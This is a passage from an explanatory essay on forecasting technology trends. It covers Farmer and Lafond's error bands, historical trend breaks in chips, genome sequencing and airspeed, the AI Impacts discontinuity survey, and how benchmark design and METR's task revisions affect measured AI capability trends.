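They estimated θ in two ways. Averaging the correlations measured in the individual series gave 0.25. Choosing the value that best reproduced the forecast errors gave 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance and widens the error band by almost 40 per cent. The next table shows the effect on the two worked cases, for a technology with solar's K of 0.15. Each figure is the factor by which the cost could exceed or fall below the forecast, with 95 per cent confidence.

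| Assumption | 20 changes, 10 years ahead | 6 changes, 2 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent shocks, K known | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63), K known | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Correlated shocks, K estimated from the same data | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The last row uses the Student distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve and allows for uncertainty in K. It is only approximate for the short record.

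With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. Farmer and Lafond's thousands of forecasts overlapped and so were not independent tests. To account for this, they simulated many artificial copies of their dataset and made the same forecasts on each. The real errors lay within the range of the simulated ones at every horizon from 1 to 20 years, though only just at one year. The model with θ at 0.25 failed this test, and the model with no correlation failed badly.

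Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors. But a single value had to fit 20 horizons at once, and it could easily have failed. The gap between the directly measured 0.25 and the fitted 0.63 is more troubling, because the larger value is probably compensating for something else, such as drifts that change over time. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that they include correlated noise partly to bring the theoretical errors up to the size of the observed ones. This hardly matters for a forecaster who only wants a reliable error band, but it means the good fit doesn't prove that the drift is constant.

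Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead were also slightly too optimistic, as costs fell more slowly than predicted. Few series are long enough to test forecasts that far ahead, so the evidence for this bias is limited.

### A forecast for solar power

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, using 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to forecast the price in 2030. The drift was −0.10 a year, so over 17 years the logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7, which takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 per watt. With K at 0.15 and θ at 0.63, the formula gives the forecast error a standard deviation of 1.03. For the 2030 price to be no lower than the 2013 price, the error would have to be at least 1.65 standard deviations, which has about a 5 per cent chance of happening. If the shocks were independent, the chance would be about 1 per cent.

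The direction of the forecast change is much more certain than its size. The forecast's 95 per cent band runs from about $0.02 to $1.13 per watt, more than a fiftyfold difference, even though the technology has a famously steady trend and three decades of data.

### How much weight the technology's own trend deserves

The method gives the technology's own past growth a shrinkage weight of 1. Company data support much lower weights, but for a long, fast series a weight of 1 is clearly better. The natural logarithm of transistor cost fell by 0.50 a year, compared with an average of about 0.11 for all 53 technologies. A forecaster who gave the transistor's own rate a weight of 0.3 would have expected a fall of about 0.23 a year, or tenfold in a decade. At its average rate, the cost fell about 150-fold per decade.

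The difference arises partly because the runs tests on companies measured whether firms kept outgrowing their peers, while Farmer and Lafond tested whether each technology kept improving at its own rate. Those rates vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one technology.

The case for giving a trend full weight is weaker when the record is short. With five yearly changes and independent shocks, the estimated drift has a standard error of K ÷ √5. For polystyrene that is 0.04, against a drift of 0.06, so five years of data are barely enough to establish that the cost is falling. Moving such estimates towards the average for similar products would probably improve the forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond did not test this. For the transistor, with 37 yearly changes, the standard error is also 0.04, but the drift is 0.50, so the estimate needs little correction.

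### Breaks inside the data

Farmer and Lafond did not model the trend breaks in their data, but they left them in. If a cost stops falling in a given year, every hindcast that starts before that year and ends after it misses badly. Farmer and Lafond pooled these errors with the rest and chose θ to match the pooled errors, so both include the effect of the breaks.

Two other results suggest that this damage was moderate. Frequent, violent breaks should have produced more extreme errors than the Student distribution allows, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign of such errors. If drifts had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse, but accuracy kept improving as they extended the window from 4 yearly changes to 16. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test a longer window.

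An error band of this kind averages over technologies whose trends broke and technologies whose trends continued, so it is too wide for a trend that will continue and too narrow for one that is about to end. The solar forecast, for example, gave a 5 per cent chance that module prices would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. The band doesn't show whether a particular technology has a reason to stop improving.

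### What gets into the dataset

The sample behind this base rate makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is, partly because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies after finding no significant improvement over the full record. Crude oil, nuclear electricity and Brazilian ethanol were among those dropped. The results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve. A forecaster in the middle of a series doesn't have the full record and can't be sure a technology belongs in that group, since one that improves for ten years and then stalls might fail the same test.

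Selection also affected which technologies entered the data in the first place. Most of the series come from published studies of falling costs, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data, which a technology that disappointed early and vanished would not have. Stock market data have a similar problem when they omit firms that were delisted. Lafond and colleagues accept that their closely related dataset probably has a strong sample bias. To check whether a few technologies drove their result, Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew in the same way. This rules out dependence on a few odd cases, but it can't reveal any bias in the full sample, because the random halves would share it.

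The sample is also narrow. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so those series end just before the 1973 oil shock raised the price of petrochemical raw materials. Only five of the 53 technologies are in computer hardware or genomics, the fields with the fastest progress.

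Nearly all the series measure cost per unit, which works well when the unit stays the same, as a kilowatt-hour does, but less well for a product like the television set, which changed between 1950 and 1970. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws add noise, so cleaner data would make forecasts more accurate. They may be right about noise, but their argument does not address the selection of successful technologies.

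Tests of performance forecasts are scarcer. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes one by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual figures fell within the predicted range. However, forecasting four years ahead from 44 years of data is an easy test, and transistor counts, unlike many AI benchmarks, have no maximum score.

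Finally, the data are yearly, and many of the figures are averages over a year. Averaging a random walk this way makes successive changes correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent. The value of 0.63 therefore partly reflects how people recorded these costs. It does not necessarily apply to a series of separate product releases, such as the AI models on a capability chart, which may have dozens of points but cover only a few years.

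### Error bands for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law, using 51 of the same technologies. In their formula, growth in cumulative production takes the place of the passing years:

**error variance = K²[τ + (total future growth)² ÷ (sum of squared past yearly growth rates)]**

If production keeps growing at its old constant rate, this reduces to K²(τ + τ²/m). If it grows twice as fast as before, the second term is four times as large, because the forecaster is extrapolating further beyond the experience used to estimate the slope. The same holds for any forecast that links progress to an input and then assumes the input will grow much faster than before.

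In these hindcasts, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though its forecasts used the industry's actual later production. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out yearly fluctuations in output, so it added little information beyond the date. For ordinary forecasts, with production growing as usual, Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler and nearly as accurate.

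The definition of experience can affect a forecast as much as the learning rate. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, compares models that differ in how much experience with one design, or in one region, lowers costs for other designs or regions. Reasonable choices about this led to materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

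### Models against expert judgement

Expert judgment is an alternative to simple extrapolation, but for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Farmer and Lafond mention this as a warning about vested interests and herding, though they want forecasters to use expert opinion alongside models.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic comparison of the two methods. They took experts' ranges for future costs from structured surveys, generated forecasts as of the same period from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and checked both against 2019 costs. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a European Commission summary, the comparison covered six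 technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser.

The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the research centre CMCC, adds that the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 costs, a common sign of overconfidence.

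Both methods tended to overestimate costs, with central forecasts above the actual costs in five of the six cases. Several related technologies progressed faster than their past trends at the same time, which Meng and colleagues suggest happened because policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Six correlated technologies over at most ten years are too little evidence to establish that extrapolation is usually too cautious, and the researchers warn against generalising. The results do count against the assumption that a forecaster who departs from a trend line should always predict slower progress.

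Expert forecasts may have stayed above the solar cost trend partly for social reasons. "Experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 per cent fall within ten years, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, even though solar had already achieved one. Experts seem more useful when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Their answers determine the reference class, and the method uses the rate at which technologies in that class have become cheaper. When it was tested on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

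### One research group, and a newer test on adoption

These studies are not fully independent. Farmer is an author of the 2013 and 2015 papers, Lafond is an author of the 2015 and 2017 papers, and all three papers draw on the same database of performance curves. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Replication by other researchers, on technologies not selected for their falling costs, would be more useful than another refinement of the formula.

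The group's newest test concerns adoption, which must level off because markets eventually fill up. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled adoption records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and backtested a flexible S-curve on them. Its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when a technology had reached only 5 per cent of its final level and the forecast looked decades ahead. This is much better than expected, given how hard it is to locate a ceiling from early data. But the sample included only technologies that had already completed their curves, and a forecaster working in real time does not know when a technology has reached 5 per cent of its final level. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that overconfident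 curve fitting is especially dangerous for technologies in their formative phase. Wagenvoort and colleagues' own forecast for solar power in 2050 is suitably wide, with a 90 per cent range from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

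## How past technology trends broke

Individual histories show what stopped a trend or sped it up, and whether anyone could have known beforehand. This makes them better suited to judging whether a particular trend is about to break, which Farmer and Lafond's pooled errors can't show. The table covers eight technologies, with a row for each break.

| Series and start | Growth before | Break | Growth after | Main cause | Did anyone see it coming? |
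|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed, 1971 | 30% a year | 2004, down | Close to zero | Heat | Yes, by 1999 |
| Processor performance, 1978 | 25% a year | Mid-1980s, up | 52% a year | Better chip architecture | Unclear |
| Processor performance | 52% a year | 2003, down | 23% a year | Heat | Yes, by 1999 |
| Processor performance | 23% a year | 2011, down | 12% a year, later 3–4% | Limits to splitting up work | Yes, in principle |
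| Transistors per chip, 1971 | Doubling every 2 years | Date disputed, down | Slower | Rising cost of further shrinking | Yes, but some too early |
| Cost of sequencing a genome, 2001 | Falling 36% a year | January 2008, faster fall | Falling about 65% a year | New sequencing method | Yes, from about 2005 |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | Falling about 65% a year | About 2015, slower fall | Falling 10% a year | Weak competition | Unclear |
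| Airspeed record, 1903 | 16 mph a year | 1956, up | 129 mph a year | Supersonic jets | Unclear |
| Airspeed record | 129 mph a year | After 1965, down | No new record since 1976 | Engine limits and lack of demand | Engineers could have |
| Highest superconducting temperature, 1911 | 0.41°C a year | 1987, up | 5.7°C a year | New class of material | No |
| Chess program ratings, 1984 | 50 points a year | None that lasted | Much the same | – | – |
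| Go program strength, 1980s | About one stone a year | 2006, up (disputed) | Faster | New search method, then neural networks | Partly |

The rates for clock speed and sequencing are approximate, because they use only the first and last figures for each period.

### A limit within one design

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second in 1971. By 2004 the company's Pentium 4 ran at close to 4 billion (4 GHz), but then the growth stopped. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*, a chip that Intel announced in June 2014 had only a marginally higher clock speed.

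The cause was heat. Hennessy (2020), in slides on the future of processors, gives power as frequency × capacitance × voltage². Each time manufacturers shrank transistors to about 0.7 of their former width, twice as many fitted into the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell to about 0.7 of their previous values, while frequency rose by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then used about half as much power (1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7²), so the chip ran no hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended when manufacturers could hardly lower the voltage any further. With voltage fixed, each transistor uses about as much power as before (1.4 × 0.7), so fitting twice as many into the same area produces twice the heat.

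KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* cites a 1999 warning from Shekhar Borkar that rising clock speeds were pushing power density past manageable limits. Intel still launched a design in 2000 that depended on ever higher clock speeds, then cancelled its planned successors in 2004. Semiconductor Engineering mentions a 2002 prediction that clock speeds would reach 30 GHz by 2010.

The optimists could point to earlier power limits, which chip manufacturers had escaped by changing the type of transistor, from bipolar to NMOS and then to CMOS (Naffziger, 2006). This time they had no replacement ready. Faster chips were still possible, but *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Academies, 2011) explains that they needed so much power that the extra speed was of doubtful economic value.

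Other measures of the same chips kept improving after heat stopped clock speeds from rising. Intel's 2014 chip had about 1.4 billion transistors, compared with 125 million in the 2004 Pentium 4. Overall performance also kept rising, but more slowly. According to slides from Simon Fraser University, it grew by about 52 per cent a year until 2003 and 23 per cent a year afterwards, when designers began to place several processor cores on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a task must run in sequence, extra cores can make the whole task at most ten times faster. In line with this limit, growth fell to 12 per cent a year from 2011 and later to 3 or 4 per cent.

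### A successor design

A new design can also make a trend steeper. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. The cost started at $95 million per genome, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, and fell to about $10 million by 2006. In January 2008 the centres switched from Sanger sequencing, which reads at most a few hundred DNA fragments at a time, to machines that read vast numbers in parallel. The cost fell from about $3 million to about $750,000 within the year.

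This break was less sudden than it looks. According to Akarinohon's *Evolution of the cost of sequencing a human genome*, NHGRI had been funding work towards a $1,000 genome since 2004. The first of the new machines went on sale in 2005. A forecaster who watched only the cost series would have seen no sign of the break until the centres changed machines.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a similar pattern in transatlantic travel. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 mph, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, but could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster every year without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. When one had the range, in 1919, it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace argues that someone who followed rocket speeds could likewise have predicted the jump in 1957, when the first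 intercontinental missile cut weapon delivery time from hours to minutes.

If an old design leads its rival by five doublings and improves by half a doubling a year, while the rival improves by one and a half, the gap closes by one doubling a year. The rival takes the lead after five years, and the growth rate of the record, meaning the best performance of any design, triples. Forecasters can estimate the date of this break if they plot both designs, but not if they plot only the record.

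It is less clear whether computer Go broke from its trend. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) estimates that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a stone being the unit of handicap between players. Pascutto's *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* describes very slow progress until 2006, followed by three jumps, which came from a new method of searching through possible moves, then neural networks, then better ways for programs to learn from their own mistakes. The early data are poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments, so how sharp the 2006 break was remains uncertain.

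When DeepMind announced in 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, some observers thought the result was at least ten years ahead of the trend. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, was less surprised. AlphaGo's largest version used 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than had been reported for any earlier Go program, and its smallest version may have been no stronger than the best rival program. Much of the apparent break therefore came from a jump in computing power. Brundage also cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the Go trend in 2011, predicted superhuman play within four years and missed by one year. Rémi Coulom, the designer of a leading Go program, had expected it to take another decade.

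### Supply bottlenecks and loss of demand

Around 2015, the cost of sequencing a genome stopped falling rapidly and levelled off at $500 to $600. Many analysts blamed a lack of competition, since Illumina owned key patents and at one point held over 90 per cent of the market for sequencing machines. A dominant supplier can slow a fall in prices, much as a shortage of raw material can.

Several rivals entered the market in 2022, as patents expired. Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) puts the price of a genome at around $200. The company's own figure may not cover the same costs as NHGRI's, but it suggests that the decline has resumed. Unlike a trend stopped by a physical limit, one stopped by a supply bottleneck can pick up again once the bottleneck clears.

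Some trends end because nobody wants to pay for the next step. The airspeed record is one case, and Grace's 2020 study contains two more. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds, and on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one. The Egyptians raised the height record from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century of pyramid building. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later. A loss of demand is hard to detect in the trend data, since growth may be fastest just before buyers lose interest.

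### More researchers for the same slope

A trend can also stay straight only because people put more and more work into it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separate the two parts:

**growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers**

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density had kept growing at a roughly constant rate, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its former level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports this as a decline of about 6.8 per cent a year. At that reduced productivity, a research workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years to double the density, instead of two.

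Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this a decline. It argues that after 25 doublings had made chips more than 30 million times as dense, there was never any reason to expect the next doubling to take as few people as the first. This is a fair point about what counts as normal, but it makes little difference to a forecaster, because the trend would still have slowed if the industry had stopped hiring. The pattern also doesn't seem limited to American chipmakers. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews related evidence from other fields, and Nintil cites a follow-up study that applied the same method outside the United States.

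The number of chip researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year, a rate an industry can keep up for decades. The training compute of leading AI models has multiplied every year, and a trend that needs its inputs to grow that fast will reach a budget limit much sooner.

### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the broadest search for sudden jumps in technology. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group collected examples of inventions that seemed to have caused abrupt progress, such as the cotton gin and the transatlantic telegraph. It then looked for historical data on what each invention had improved.

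The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 and had been growing by 2 units a year, and five years later a new invention took it to 800. The increase of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers counted a jump more than 10 years ahead of the trend as a discontinuity, and one at least 100 years ahead as a large discontinuity. They called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

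Of 38 technology trends examined, 20 contained at least one discontinuity. There were 88 discontinuities in all. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were also robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first nuclear weapons and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables.

The number of discontinuities depends heavily on which curve the researchers expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows 11 discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself rises. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

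A discontinuity is a jump in the level of a trend and need not change its growth rate, but Grace found that the two often happened together. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in growth rate at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the printing press arrived in the 15th century, for example, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The land speed record went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year at about the time the first jet-powered cars appeared. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should raise their estimates of both the current level and future growth.

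Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for trends in all other measures. The only two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had none.

The researchers chose trends they thought were likely to contain jumps, so they describe the frequencies they found as a loose upper bound for trends in general. They also looked only for sudden progress, so a trend that stalled, as clock speed did in 2004, would not have counted.

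### Slowdowns forecast too early

Forecasters have also predicted many slowdowns that didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten cites official forecasts that kept predicting a levelling-off in solar power. These came from successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Suppose the amount of solar power added each year grows by 25 per cent, but a forecaster assumes it will stay flat. After five years, actual additions will be about three times the forecast. If the forecaster starts again from the higher figure and still assumes no growth, the next five-year forecast will be wrong by the same factor, because only the starting level has been updated and not the growth rate.

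The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, it repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but the decline continued. It has to slow eventually, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that this may have happened in South Korea in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. However, Astral Codex Ten chose these cases to illustrate an error and did not count the slowdowns that official forecasters predicted correctly.

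People date the end of Moore's law differently, partly because they mean different things by it. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) asks whether it died in 2014, and a reader replies that it died in 2005, when the programmer Herb Sutter drew attention to the problem with processor speeds. Clock speeds stopped rising around then, but transistor counts kept growing and were eleven times higher in Intel's 2014 chip than in its 2004 chip. Doubling every two years would have meant a 32-fold increase, so growth had probably slowed, although comparing two chips gives only a rough estimate. Hennessy's slides also show a slowdown in Intel's processors by 2020.

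Even a limit derived from physics may apply only to known designs. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only at very low temperatures. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in an unexpected class of ceramics, and by 1988 the record had reached about 125 kelvin.

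An observer of computer chess in 2013 could easily have mistaken a pause in progress for saturation. That year, Grace found that the top ratings had jumped in 2008 and then stopped rising. On one important list, the jump came when the organisers introduced both faster hardware and a strong new program. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, with data up to 2018, treats the jump as four years' progress at once in an otherwise very regular series. Ratings may still level off near 4,000, as Friedel argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, but that would be because the scale measures players against one another, not because programs had stopped improving.

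### A break rate per decade

The eight series in the table cover a combined 380 years or so and contain 11 breaks, or about 0.3 per decade. Five of the breaks were accelerations and six were slowdowns. If breaks came at random at that rate, a ten-year forecast would have about a 25 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a thirty-year forecast about a 60 per cent chance.

These figures show only that breaks are neither rare nor constant. The eight series were not chosen at random, so the figures are not a base rate. Moore's law is famous because it lasted for decades, while few people remember a trend that failed after four years, which biases the estimated break rate downward. Several other series are in the table because they contain a dramatic break, which biases it upward. The table also counts the heat limit on chips twice, once for clock speed and once for performance, and the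 number of rows depends on how strictly a break is defined.

The AI Impacts survey does not provide a usable base rate for how often trends break. On average, its trends had a large, robust discontinuity in 0.1 per cent of years, or about 1 per cent per decade. But that average includes centuries with hardly any data, and it leaves out slowdowns and smaller changes in slope. The count of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply can't be converted into a rate per decade, because some histories in the survey span two years and others thousands. A usable base rate would require a large sample of trends that researchers chose before knowing how they ended, including those that failed early.

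## Checking what a capability trend measures

An AI capability score depends on the questions chosen for the test, whereas a solar module's price or an aircraft's speed is the same whoever measures it. The line on a chart of AI capability can therefore bend because the testers changed the questions, so the first thing to check is whether it would bend if only the test changed.

### How a percentage score saturates

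Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. In the simplest formula from test theory, that percentage depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, the model scores 50 per cent. Suppose the best model's ability starts at 1 and rises by one unit a year. Each year's best model takes an easy test with a difficulty of 3 and a hard test with a difficulty of 7.

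| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard test | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Progress on the easy test peaks at 23 points a year and falls to about 1 point by year 8, when scores on the hard test rise by 23 points. A forecaster who extended the easy test's line from year 4 would predict a score of 119 per cent by year 6.

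Solving the formula for ability straightens the line, but near the ceiling the estimate depends on very few questions. On a 200-question test, scores of 98 and 99 per cent differ by two questions. The formula converts that difference into 0.7 units of ability, or about eight months of progress in this example, so two mistakes in the answer key could shift the estimate by the same amount.

### One scale for many benchmarks

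Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, so the series can continue after any single test saturates. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and adds a discrimination, which is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability:

**score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))**

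A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73 per cent if the discrimination is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 2. Epoch AI starts with only the scores and searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce them. Examiners use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exam papers. They usually fit each question separately, while the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question.

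Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. In the example above, a model that scores 27 per cent on the easy test has an ability of 2. A later model scores 88 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one, so its ability is 5. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73 per cent, so its ability is 8. The first and third models share no test, yet the method places them six units apart.

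That distance depends heavily on the discriminations. If the hard test had a discrimination of 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the third model at 6.5, and its gain over the second would be half as large.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR ties difficulty to something outside the test. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

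**ln(odds of success) = a − b × log₂(task length)**

An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, an AI with a two-hour horizon completes 33% of four-hour tasks and 67% of one-hour tasks. It completes 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI works, and AIs are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

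shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that the straight line on METR's chart follows almost automatically from the choice of curve. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each additional task solved multiplies the horizon by roughly the same factor. This is a fair description of how scores become horizons, but it doesn't explain the steady pace. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the fit makes no use of release dates. Nothing in it forces new models to solve additional tasks at regular intervals.

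### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR changed its test suite and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, which is close to an experiment on whether changing the test would change the trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Estimate | Old suite | New suite | Change |
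|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |

The older models' estimates fell and the newer ones' rose, which made the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. In a two-year forecast, a doubling time of 165 days gives 21-fold growth, and one of 131 days gives 48-fold.

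METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but found that this explained little of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at seven months, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of re-testing them.

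Another weak point is the data on how long the tasks take people. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. An error that multiplied every task's length by the same factor would shift the whole line without changing its slope, but an error confined to the long tasks would change the slope too. If those tasks took people half as long as METR assumes, the newest models' horizons could fall by as much as half, while GPT-4's would hardly change.

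*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the time humans need for each task as uncertain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the trend's slope.

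### Near the top of the suite

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval on the old suite was 4.4 times the estimate. Adding more long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times.

The improvement did not last long. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in the same post that colleagues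 might struggle to build enough long tasks of the same kind.

METR published new measurements in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially.

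Adding longer tasks raises the longest horizon the suite can measure, and enough of them should narrow the confidence intervals for the strongest models. But it also changes the test again. If open-ended tasks are harder for AIs than tidy ones of the same length, adding them would lower the newest models' measured horizons most, and the trend line could bend downwards even though no model had changed. A forecaster should therefore not join the new points to the old ones unless METR has run some of the same models on both suites.

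### Whether capability has equal units

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, made a more basic objection in August 2026. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, so it makes sense to say that warming has sped up. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like this, and that "accelerating" may therefore have no fixed meaning.

The distance between two models on the ECI depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes. Curves of other shapes can also fit the benchmark scores, and they would give different distances but much the same ranking. Benchmark designers also build tests that separate current models, so the scale changes as the models do. Lewis notes that the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, about when many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared. These had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older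 benchmarks and suited the new reasoning models, so the tests may explain some of the faster rise.

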